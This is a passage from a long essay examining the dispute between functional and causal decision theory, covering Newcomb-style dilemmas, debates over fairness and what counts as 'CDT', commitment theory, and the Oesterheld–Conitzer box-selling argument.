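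Greene compares the choice between such tests to the design of an experiment. An experimenter who wants to know what an act achieves will vary the act and hold fixed everything causally independent of it, including the contents of the boxes. She will find that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. To learn what a decision theory achieves, she will assign theories to people before the predictor studies them, and she will find that the one-boxing theories make people rich. Both experiments are sound, but Greene thinks that people who have only the first in mind are bound to be baffled by anyone who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. He notes that Frank Arntzenius called people who leave the money "insane".

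The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further. It argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language. But people can agree about what each experiment would show and still disagree about which result is relevant to rational choice.

### Which measure do Yudkowsky and Soares use?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle on one measure of performance. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects and groups more than a dozen of their statements about it. In some, they say that agents who follow FDT get more utility. In others, they measure the average an agent would get by facing the same dilemma repeatedly, or what theories "tend to achieve in practice". Sometimes they restrict the comparison to a class of "fair" problems. When they argue from utility for one-boxing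 with transparent boxes, they first say how often each type of agent sees a full box and then conclude that FDT agents get more "in expectation". They don't say who holds this expectation, or when.

These shifts don't change the totals in their examples, since they assume that the agents' beliefs are accurate. But all these measures leave out the row of the table that causal decision theorists care about most. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge it only in passing, when they discuss an imperfect blackmailer and say that their FDT agent will choose the act with the best overall expectation even if she does badly in the world she observes.

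The termite letter shows that Yudkowsky and Soares can't mean the average outcome among people who face the choice. Among those who get the letter, everyone who pays loses $1,000, and everyone who refuses has termites and loses $1,000,000. A follower of EDT could point to these losses and ask the refusers why they aren't rich. Yudkowsky and Soares think the refusers are right, but refusers do better on average only if one also counts people who never get a letter. If p is the chance of termites, people who would pay lose $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average, while people who would refuse lose only $1,000,000p.

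One objection to Yudkowsky and Soares compares the wrong groups of people. Adelstein says that in the smoking lesion case, followers of EDT will on average be healthier than other people, because they are less likely to smoke. MacAskill similarly says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. But the lesion makes people love smoking, and nothing in the story connects it with the decision theory they follow. Suppose half the followers of each theory have the lesion. EDT's followers abstain and average $500,000, while CDT's followers smoke and average $501,000. Abstainers are healthier than smokers only in a mixed population where the lesion influences who abstains.

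### A contest with equal chances

Wells accepts arguments from riches when everyone has the same opportunities. He has designed a problem that meets this condition, and EDT loses in it.

In Wells's example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free, which yields $1,000 on average, or buy it for $3,000, which loses $2,000 on average. A reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy and controls a light. She turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and she expects the agent to buy. In the other two cases, she tosses a coin. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

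Suppose a follower of EDT looks, sees that the light is on, and thinks the predictor is infallible. If she buys, the predictor expected her to buy, and the light could then be on only if the box held the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and she expects to gain about $2,667, so she buys. If the light is off, she also buys, because she expects to lose about $3,667 by buying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free. Since she can foresee all this, she pays $2,000 not to look and takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a follower of CDT, who looks, ignores the light and takes the box for free, gains $1,000 on average.

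An FDT agent would do the same as the CDT agent, because the output of her decision function has no bearing on the coin. So this contest gives Yudkowsky and Soares another reason to reject EDT, but it doesn't distinguish their theory from CDT. In the problems that do distinguish the two, the agents had unequal opportunities by Wells's standard.

### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone she expects to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would miss out. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They call Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why anyone takes one box.

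Yudkowsky and Soares admit in footnote 15 of "Functional Decision Theory" that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This game responds only to what people do, so it seems to satisfy their rough definition of fairness. But Fiona always loses it, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's score with that of Carl, their CDT agent, in a matching game where he must act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one. Their conclusion says that they would like a formal test of fairness and do not yet know "what optimality consists in".

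Given these admissions, it would be unfair to accuse them of hiding the problem. They also word their claim about fair dilemmas cautiously, though not in the abstract or the opening pages.

Schwarz raises a problem that a more precise definition wouldn't solve, which is that each school can read "depends" in its own way and win by its own test. If the outcome must depend evidentially on the agent's behaviour, EDT will often do better than FDT, as it does among people who open the termite letter. If it must depend causally on her behaviour alone, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in box B. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not in all. He thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

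Adelstein argues that Newcomb's problem is no fairer than a game that rewards people for being disposed to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that his game rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. But he also makes a simpler version of Schwarz's point, which is that if FDT does best at getting the utility that depends on one's algorithm, CDT does best at getting the utility that one's act causes, and a neutral judge has no reason to prefer either description.

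It is therefore fair to say that agents who follow CDT end up poorer, on average, in Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker. But saying without qualification that FDT outperforms CDT wrongly suggests that the two sides agree on how to measure performance.

### Demski's answer

Abram Demski proposed a more precise standard after reading a draft of MacAskill's critique. As he understands it, FDT is supposed to do well by expected utility "with respect to the prior", meaning the probabilities that define the decision problem before the agent observes anything. MacAskill replied that, if so, it was striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions this criterion. He was right that they never name it as the standard for comparing theories, though they do calculate with such probabilities when their FDT agent chooses between the transparent boxes.

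In his comments on the published critique, Demski agreed that they had "dropped the ball". He thought they could have defined fairness clearly in a simple setting, such as one-player games drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Such a tree can't represent a reward for following a particular theory, so every problem in it is fair. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility from the root of the tree. UDT recommends that policy even when one of its steps looks bad to an agent who has reached that point. Demski thinks the paper left this out because it concentrated on harder cases, in which the agent is uncertain about mathematical facts and her prior expectation is unclear.

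MacAskill objected that the standard gives silly advice about sandwiches. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by your old beliefs, so the standard would recommend it. Demski answered that the prior evaluates policies for responding to evidence. If your prior gave avocado a 60 per cent chance of being your favourite, always choosing it would satisfy you 60 per cent of the time, whereas tasting both and choosing the one you like would always satisfy you.

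This answers the objection and gives Demski's standard a clear meaning, but it doesn't make the standard neutral. In the transparent problem, the prior favours one-boxing because the tree starts before the prediction, so the prediction can depend on the policy. A follower of CDT who could choose a policy at that point would also choose one-boxing. She disagrees about whether she should still follow that policy once the predictor has left.

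### Bomb and Procreation

MacAskill's Bomb case is the hardest case for Demski's standard. The predictor errs so rarely that, judged by the prior probabilities, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than 100 trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning. But she can see that the left box will kill her and that the right one costs $100.

Demski compares the objection to a gambler calling a bet at excellent odds irrational after losing it. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back his bet, MacAskill's agent can still walk away from the bomb. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, attributes the apparent irrationality to predictors that respond to what an agent would do in situations that may never arise.

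Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, gave a milder example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't. She will pay your winnings only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. Once you have lost, you gain nothing by paying, so you should keep your dollar under MacAskill's principle that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one. But people who would keep it can't expect to collect when they win, while people who would pay make 50 cents a game on average. Many readers who would never choose the bomb may feel some inclination to pay here, although the two cases have the same structure.

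In Procreation, Schwarz's case about whether to have a child, FDT does badly even by a measure that usually favours it. Schwarz allows that one might ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximise its lifetime utility. The engineer can't influence whether the agent's father had children, so she should build an agent that follows CDT, because it will stay childless.

Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. One could look for one by comparing families in which father and child follow the same theory. A father who follows CDT would probably have no child, so few children in CDT families would exist to enjoy their better lives. To count this as a win for FDT, one would have to include the people who never existed and decide what score to give them.

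## Did the two sides mean the same thing by "decision theory"?

Whether causal decision theorists lose depends partly on whether one evaluates single acts or the rules that produce them. In November 2019 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that this difference lies behind much of the dispute over CDT. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI had said there that he found Schwarz's and MacAskill's critiques unpersuasive, although disagreeing with the obvious experts is "always tricky". Garfinkel, who is fairly sympathetic to CDT, thought the two communities were using the name "CDT" for different things.

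Garfinkel used "R_CDT" for the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value, and "P_CDT" for the procedure of taking only acts that are rational under R_CDT. He thinks philosophers who argue about "CDT" mostly mean R_CDT, while people in AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. He said that talk of "using" CDT sounds as odd to a philosopher as talk of using deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

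Someone can believe R_CDT without wanting an agent to run P_CDT. Suppose an engineer who believes R_CDT is building a robot that will meet a Newcomb predictor, and the predictor will study the finished robot. Building a robot is an act, so she judges it by its effects. A robot that takes only box B will earn far more on average than one that runs P_CDT. Under R_CDT, she should therefore build the one-boxer, even though R_CDT also implies that the robot will act irrationally when it leaves $1,000 behind. The same reasoning applies if she can reprogram herself. Garfinkel knew a few other people who favoured CDT, and as far as he could tell, none of them wanted to build AI systems that always follow it.

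Philosophers call a standard "self-effacing" if it sometimes tells people not to try to follow it. Utilitarianism may be self-effacing, since people who calculate the total happiness from every act waste time and make others distrust them. Most moral philosophers don't consider this a decisive objection.

### Judging people as well as acts

MacAskill explains the distinction with chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but that standard doesn't help her much in choosing an opening move, so she needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he adds that a theory has to specify what it evaluates, which might be acts, characters, motives or sets of rules. Some theories evaluate one thing by way of another. The philosopher Brad Hooker, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences and judges an act by whether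 it conforms to the best set, so for him the right act need not have the best consequences. MacAskill could not tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares wanted FDT to assess acts, agents or decision procedures, or whether it should assess acts directly.

If they were asking which procedure an agent should run, he doubts that the answer is FDT. No brain could carry out the calculations that FDT, CDT or EDT requires at every moment. The best procedure for a real agent would be a messy collection of shortcuts that depended on her computing power and the world she lived in.

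MacAskill himself suggests "global" CDT, on which the right act, character, rule or decision procedure is the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is then the right act, but the right sort of person to be may be someone who cooperates, for instance if she will face many such dilemmas or if other people can tell what she is like. He doesn't accept the usual description of this as "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act that results from it is irrational, so no single thing is both.

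Global CDT gives a causal decision theorist much of what MIRI wanted from FDT. But MacAskill's examples all involve the good effects of being a cooperative person, and a disposition can't affect a prediction made before the agent could acquire it. In the retro blackmail case, the blackmailer already has the trading program's original code, so on this view the program still has no reason to become disposed to refuse.

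### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Garfinkel and rejected most of his diagnosis. He thinks "what makes a decision good?" is the same question for brains and machines, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators even though they add numbers by different methods. He also doesn't see a deep difference between a person who builds an AI to solve a problem and an agent who improves her own reasoning, because the agent is also delegating a task to her future self.

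He also denied that MIRI's researchers were mainly interested in procedures. He said they chose the name "functional" over something like "algorithmic" because their theory concerns what an agent does, not the mental steps she takes to get there. Two FDT agents can cooperate even if they reach the same choices by quite different computations. The researchers took up the subject, he said, because the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT in some cases had convinced them that people misunderstood decision-making, even at the level of the criterion of rightness. They weren't motivated by fear that somebody would program CDT into an AI.

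On his account, their criterion is success, which places MIRI in the tradition Preston Greene calls "success-first" decision theory. Greene compares decision theorists to engineers when they invent decision rules and to scientists when they test them. They want to know how well a rule brings about what has value, much as a pharmaceutical researcher wants to know how well a drug treats a disease. Besides David Gauthier, Greene's examples include Edward McClennen, who in 1990 defended rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability", and Christopher Meacham, who in 2010 proposed that we have some reason to prefer one theory to another if we expect its followers to be generally richer.

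Bensinger thinks UDT makes this tradition easier to defend. When the only serious candidates were CDT and EDT, each did better than the other on some problems, so "choose the theory that succeeds" gave no clear answer. He believes UDT beats both, as far as any theory can beat another.

Bensinger then turned Garfinkel's distinction against CDT. He said that supporters of FDT treat the gap between CDT's criterion and the procedure it recommends as one of their main objections, so they haven't overlooked it. By CDT's own standard, an agent should stop following CDT and adopt son-of-CDT, which he finds much less natural than CDT. He imagines an election in which UDT agents vote as a bloc because they know they think alike. A voter who switched to son-of-CDT on her 20th birthday would take account of a summer she spent with the others after that birthday, when their views converged, but would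 ignore the summer before it and the childhood they shared. He sees no principled reason for the birthday to matter.

Garfinkel doubted that she would coordinate with the others, because changing her own rule doesn't change their votes. On Soares and Fallenstein's account of son-of-CDT, she has a reason to coordinate if her new rule influenced how the others came to think, but not if they all came to think alike by reading the same books.

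Garfinkel agreed that being self-effacing counts against R_CDT, but he thought the alternative, which he called R_UDT, had a worse fault. Under R_UDT, roughly, an act is rational only if an agent would choose it by following the procedure that would produce the most expected value if she followed it consistently over her lifetime. This violates a principle he calls "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it isn't rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. His example is MacAskill's Bomb, where the agent who takes the left box can see that it will kill her.

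Bensinger answered that a general policy of obeying this principle makes things worse, so an agent who followed CDT would rewrite herself to stop obeying it. She would then have given up the feature that made CDT attractive, and might as well have adopted UDT. Garfinkel replied that this repeated the point about self-effacement. He said that no criterion can satisfy both demands in every case, and that he could offer only his intuition that breaking "Don't Make Things Worse" is the more serious failure.

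Another commenter asked whether they should conclude that no criterion is correct. Kenneth Arrow proved a similar result about elections, that no method of ranking three or more candidates satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Garfinkel thought it was at least as natural to drop one of the demands. Someone who decides that an all-knowing, all-powerful and all-good God could not have allowed evil may still believe in God but no longer believe he is all-good. But Garfinkel allowed that there might be no correct criterion, in which case academic decision theorists are debating a question that has no answer.

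By this point the two men were using words the same way, and their disagreement was philosophical. They disagreed about how much it counts against a standard of rational action when, by that standard, people should become agents who will violate it. Causal decision theorists have a position on this question.

But R_UDT is Garfinkel's formulation, and it doesn't quite match FDT. In Schwarz's Procreation case, the agent would do best over her lifetime by following a procedure that leaves her childless. R_UDT therefore seems to count having a child as irrational, whereas FDT, as Schwarz applies it, recommends having one.

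### What Yudkowsky and Soares wrote

The FDT paper supports both readings of "CDT". After writing out CDT's equation, Yudkowsky and Soares say one can read it as a constraint on how agents should act, as advice, or as a step-by-step procedure for choosing. The constraint is close to R_CDT, and the procedure is a version of P_CDT.

For much of the paper, the reader can take "decision theory" to mean either the constraint or the procedure, because both pick out the same act in each dilemma. The difference matters once Yudkowsky and Soares argue from results. Agents who run the procedure end up poor, but this shows that the constraint is wrong only if following a correct standard of rational action must also be profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to arguing for this premise when they say that anyone would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and ask whether it wouldn't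 then be strange if some other theory were the correct theory of rationality.

Someone who believes R_CDT can answer that it isn't strange. She might be glad that her daughter has the disposition and still think that some of the acts it produces are irrational, just as a utilitarian might be glad to have children who never think about total happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares were entitled to reject this answer, but academic readers would have expected them to discuss it.

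MacAskill's remark that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT is only partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about which acts are rational, and Garfinkel noted that their abstract presents the theory in terms of normative principles. But Yudkowsky and Soares defend these claims with evidence about procedures. Adelstein goes further than MacAskill in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, saying that questions about desirable dispositions, or about how to program an AI, "aren't what decision theory is about". One LessWrong reader called this "tendentious" and accused him of trying to win the argument by definition. The reader had a point, since people in the success-first tradition also see themselves as giving a theory of rational decisions.

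Several other words in the dispute have a double meaning.

| Term | Usual sense among causal decision theorists | Usual sense among FDT's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| "CDT agent" | someone whose acts meet CDT's standard, however she arrives at them | an agent that applies CDT's formula at each choice |
| "rational" | best, given what the agent can still affect | what a successful way of deciding would select |
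| "would", in "what would happen if" | holds fixed whatever the act doesn't influence | lets everything vary that depends on the output of the agent's decision function |
| "dominates" | is better in every state of the world that the act can't influence | has a different meaning for each decision theory |
| "decision theory" | a family of views that share a standard | often one particular algorithm |

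The double meaning of "CDT agent" causes the most confusion. "CDT agents leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000" is usually true of agents who run the procedure and had no chance to bind themselves. But readers can easily take it as a claim about people who believe CDT, many of whom would have hired the guard.

### FDT as an umbrella term

Critics of FDT also misread their opponents. Schwarz and MacAskill took FDT to be a single theory and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't finished it. MacAskill called it "a promissory note". Abram Demski replied, in the first comment under MacAskill's critique, that he understood FDT as an umbrella term for decision theories in MIRI's style, so its vagueness was "partly by design".

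Nobody could have learned this from the paper. Bensinger gave the reason in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between MIRI researchers and two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. He explained that Yudkowsky and Soares called FDT "a decision theory", not a family of them, because they were writing for mainstream philosophers, who call CDT a decision theory even though they have spelled it out in dozens of ways. People around MIRI draw finer distinctions. Bensinger guessed that, given ten distinct algorithms, they might count eight decision theories where a philosopher would count two.

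This makes the paper's treatment of CDT look odder. Yudkowsky and Soares used "decision theory" in the philosophers' broad sense for their own view, so that one name covered several possible versions. But they wrote out an equation for only Pearl's version of CDT.

Joe Carlsmith, one of the Open Philanthropy participants and a philosopher by training, had been thinking of FDT as "updateless CDT". He took it to mean choosing a whole policy by the beliefs one had before observing anything, and comparing policies by asking counterfactual questions in the way CDT does. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI told him that there were really three independent choices to make:

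- whether to think of oneself as an algorithm or as a physical object
- whether to evaluate options with counterfactuals, as in CDT, or with conditional probabilities, as in EDT
- whether to use everything one has observed or only one's prior beliefs

These give eight combinations. Garrabrant thought the paper was mostly about the choice between algorithm and physical object. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant to favour the algorithm and the prior, but to take no side between counterfactuals and conditional probabilities. They used counterfactuals because these seemed easier to explain, and he thought they had failed to make clear that other versions were possible. Carlsmith's reading was reasonable, given what they had published.

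MIRI's researchers disagreed about what FDT covers. According to Demski, an FDT agent may or may not ignore her observations when she evaluates policies, and one who uses them is basically following TDT, Yudkowsky's earlier theory. Bensinger didn't think FDT was supposed to include TDT. Demski also thought Garrabrant's first choice should have three options, because someone can believe she controls what all her copies do without realising that she controls her whole policy. Such a person might take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and be baffled by the transparent version. Demski thought this had once been common on LessWrong.

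Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't call their theory "UDT" because that name seemed less likely to catch on and had come to stand for too many different things. Another reason, according to Soares, was that Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, doesn't endorse the paper's emphasis on causal graphs. Dai hopes for an approach closer to ordinary conditional probability, and Soares recalled that this was partly why Dai declined to be a co-author.

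FDT is hard to criticise because it comes in different versions. An objection to the graphs doesn't apply to a version built on conditional probabilities, nor does an objection to ignoring what one can see apply to a version that uses all the evidence. When MacAskill or Schwarz attacks the version in the paper, a defender can always reply that a different one is what matters.

### "You are being blackmailed"

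Even people who had read each other carefully could end up in this position. In his post on FDT, Schwarz had imagined someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, she should refuse, because someone who would refuse to pay would probably not have been blackmailed. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asked. "You are being blackmailed."

In January 2019, a LessWrong user called dxu replied that Schwarz was assuming that the circumstances that lead to a situation are irrelevant once you are in it. dxu called this assumption extremely persuasive but false, and wrote that academic philosophers are "nearly incapable of recognizing it as an assumption".

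To show what is wrong with it, dxu imagined a superintelligence that predicts how a chess game between you and Garry Kasparov would go, and gives you $500 if it predicts that you would win. The game never takes place, but whether you get the money depends on how you would have played. From inside the imagined game, you find yourself in a white void with Kasparov across the board. If the superintelligence doesn't predict by running a simulation, nobody ever has that experience. A novelist could still write the scene, and how you would play in it still determines whether you get the $500.

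dxu then claimed that one can read every dilemma in the FDT paper this way. The person who has received the blackmail demand might be the real you, or might be a hypothetical you whose behaviour the blackmailer is working out. If you pay, you are almost certainly real. If you refuse, you are very probably hypothetical, and your refusal has protected your real self from the demand.

A reader told Schwarz about this in May 2020, and Schwarz replied that dxu "seems to have misunderstood my post". He said he had claimed only that FDT is counterintuitive, that he found the arguments for it unpersuasive, and that the paper presented an underdeveloped theory badly. He did think that how someone got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what they should do in it. He knew that FDT denies this, but he found no argument against his view in the paper or in dxu's comment. He was also sure that he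 was real, not hypothetical, and that nothing he could do would change that.

Schwarz has the stronger case on who misread whom. In his post, he describes FDT's reasoning accurately and admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, so he almost certainly knew he was making an assumption. But dxu was right that FDT's supporters don't share that assumption, and a rhetorical question won't persuade them to accept it.

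Another commenter identified a dilemma in dxu's argument. Perhaps the blackmailer predicts by creating a conscious simulation, so that you really can't tell which of the two you are. CDT may then tell you to refuse as well, because a simulated refusal causes the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. Suppose that paying costs $1,000, refusing costs $1,000,000, and you care only about the real person's money. Let s be your credence that you are the simulation, and L the amount that the real person will lose if she gets a demand. If you are real, refusing costs her an extra $999,000, and if you are simulated, it saves her L. So under CDT you should refuse if

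s × L > (1 − s) × $999,000

If you expect the real person to refuse, L is $1,000,000, and you should refuse as long as s is above about 0.49975. If you expect her to pay, L is $1,000, and you should refuse only if s is above 0.999. Whether CDT and FDT recommend the same choice depends on the figures, but CDT can handle the case without changing its standard.

Or perhaps the blackmailer runs no simulation and just notices that you look nervous. You would then have to be unsure whether you exist at all, which Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" suggests is impossible. The commenter said that some philosophical view might make sense of such uncertainty, but Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't stated one, so it was premature to blame philosophers for failing to see their own assumptions.

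A similar exchange followed in October 2022, when a reader accused Schwarz of major mistakes, including the claim that FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 even if the blackmailer is fallible. The reader objected that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes targets people regardless of what they would do. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he replied that there are possible cases in which the blackmailer is highly, though not perfectly, reliable and FDT recommends not paying the dollar, which was enough for his argument. He added that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was another reason academic philosophers had not taken up the theory.

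### Commitment theory

Some recent writers have tried to settle the dispute by arguing that the two sides are answering different questions. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who wrote about FDT with Ben Levinstein and Ted Shear in a 2025 paper, thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which algorithm is rational. We expect the rational algorithm to produce rational acts, but he takes Newcomb's problem to show that it sometimes doesn't. He compares this to the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

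Easwaran was commenting on the most ambitious attempt to reconcile the two sides, Elias Schmied's July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Schmied starts from the shared view that you should commit in advance to refusing blackmail if you can. Since you don't know which predictors you will meet, he suggests making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory can then continue to study which acts are rational, while commitment theory studies what the great commitment covers, or as Schmied puts it, "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

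A traveller who has made this commitment stands at the cash machine in Parfit's city. She sees no benefit in paying her rescuer and thinks it irrational to pay. She pays anyway, because that is the kind of person she has become, and she realises that this is why he rescued her. Schmied tells the Bomb case in the same way. His agent panics, reaches for the safe box, finds that she can't betray her past self, and burns. He doesn't expect readers to like this ending, but he thinks it makes her choice conceivable, whereas FDT's appeal to what the predictor would have done makes it sound mad.

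In Garfinkel's terms, Schmied keeps R_CDT but recommends a different procedure. MacAskill's global CDT does much the same. Schmied thinks his version is simpler because it replaces separate verdicts on characters, rules and acts with one principle. He also argues that it covers a case global CDT misses. A predictor looks up the twentieth digit of pi, which you don't know. If the digit is odd, she will give you a large sum, provided she predicts that you would have paid her a small one if it were even. It is even, and she asks you to pay. Once you know the digit is even, you know that you could never have won the large sum, so your present beliefs give you no reason to be disposed to pay. You would have had a reason to acquire that disposition only if you had thought of the case before you learned the digit. Schmied's great commitment is meant to cover cases that nobody had thought of.

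Schmied calls it tautologically good to make the great commitment, but Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge suggests that whether it is beneficial depends on which predictors exist. It is also doubtful that a person could keep the commitment. One reader said he would hand over a few hundred dollars for the sake of his past self but would not burn to death for him. Schmied regards whether people could keep the commitment as an empirical question about human psychology.

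The responses to the proposal suggest that the disagreement isn't just about words. Yudkowsky replied that an agent who makes such a commitment for CDT's reasons ends up with son-of-CDT, which is not FDT. He also corrected Easwaran, saying that FDT compares the outputs a fixed algorithm might return, not different algorithms, because an algorithm can't be other than it is. He regarded both accounts as common misunderstandings of his view, not as easier ways of explaining it. Schmied answered that the difference between son-of-CDT and FDT hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for it to show.

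Wei Dai objected for a different reason. He thought Schmied was asking LessWrong to give up the fight over what "rational" means. Dai cared more about winning that fight than about making the theory's recommendations palatable, and he wasn't even sure what those recommendations were. He would not concede that we should make our future selves irrational until someone had ruled out the more elegant view that we should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested saying that rationality has two sides, one studied by decision theory and the other by commitment theory. Dai feared that this would persuade people but cause more confusion later, and he asked whether Schmied had tried it in conversation, which Schmied had not.

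### An argument about metaphysics

Schmied doesn't think commitment theory is the whole truth either. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his summary of the post's series, he calls it the right place to start. The next post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, also from July 2026, is about the case commitment theory leaves out. In that case, an AI receives a blackmail demand the moment it starts running, before it has had a chance to make any commitments. Under FDT it should still refuse. Schmied thinks FDT departs from an ordinary view of the world only in this kind of case, and that both sides keep arguing about everything else.

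He sees three ways to make sense of refusing:

- There are other branches of reality in which the AI hasn't received a demand, and its refusal makes things go better there.
- There is only one reality, and refusing makes it the case that the demand never came.
- The AI is, or might be, an abstract computation that the blackmailer's prediction and its own behaviour both depend on.

These are claims about what exists, and most people don't accept them on first hearing. Schmied is sympathetic to them, but he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as though FDT needed no such claims. He finds this "almost deceptive" and says it confused their referees. He would have preferred a paper that began with the widely held view that minds are computations and showed what strange conclusions about choice follow from it.

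Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they offer a rule for ranking outputs, which one can apply without believing in other branches or abstract selves. They also acknowledge that the hypotheticals in their theory contain impossibilities, and argue that CDT's do too. Schmied answers that a causal decision theorist may imagine an impossible act, but she doesn't imagine that her act could make her present situation impossible. The rule alone also gives the AI no reason to care about it. If told that FDT agents seldom receive such demands, the AI can reply that it has received one.

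Dai's comment on the post supports Schmied's history of the subject more than his suspicion of deceit. Dai stated UDT's assumptions explicitly in his first post on it in 2009. The decision-maker was a program that cares what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and Dai suggested taking seriously the idea that all such structures exist. In the comment, he agreed that the presentation of FDT had played down these assumptions, but he had reviewed a draft of the paper and didn't recall noticing this at the time. He also knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT, and attributed FDT's greater fame mainly to academic publication and Yudkowsky's preference for it.

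In an earlier remark that Schmied quotes, Dai suggested that MIRI had "mispositioned" FDT by presenting it as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought shows that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Dai finds his own theory puzzling too. An agent who ignores her observations can perhaps justify doing so by supposing that all possible worlds exist. But when she is uncertain about mathematics, she would have to suppose that impossible worlds exist as well, which Dai says seems to make no sense.

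## Does the case against causal decision theory survive a fair statement of it?

An argument against CDT only has to show that CDT, described in a way its defenders accept, gives bad advice. It doesn't have to rely on FDT, or on the metaphysics that Schmied and Dai think FDT needs. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to CDT since 1978, and researchers interested in AI have more recently added others, in papers that state CDT more carefully than the one Schwarz refereed.

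### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is right with 75 per cent probability, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee.

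| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys contains money only if she was wrong. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses 25 cents, whereas under EDT he would keep his dollar.

Under CDT he can't affect what is in the boxes, so he values them by his present credences. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, and box 2 contains money if she predicted box 1 or neither, so

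P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

Since the two probabilities add up to at least 1, at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The figures are right. The argument assumes only that the buyer's credences about the boxes stay the same whichever act he considers. The seller filled the boxes yesterday, so this assumption also holds under the formulas of Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce, and the argument doesn't depend on Pearl's graphs.

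The case also avoids a weakness of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that she could not have got more. Here the buyer could have declined and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that every decision theory does badly against someone who rewards its rivals, but they point out that such rewards don't provide a general way to make a theory's followers pay for something they were free to refuse. A seller who could get money from CDT's followers in this way would have a reason to seek them out.

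A causal decision theorist can still give a version of the old reply about riches. When the seller expects someone to decline, she fills both boxes, so people who decline usually pass up a $2 profit. But the reply is less comfortable here than in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer knows beforehand that whichever box he buys, he will wish he had bought the other, while a two-boxer never wishes she had taken one box.

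### Ways of refusing the offer

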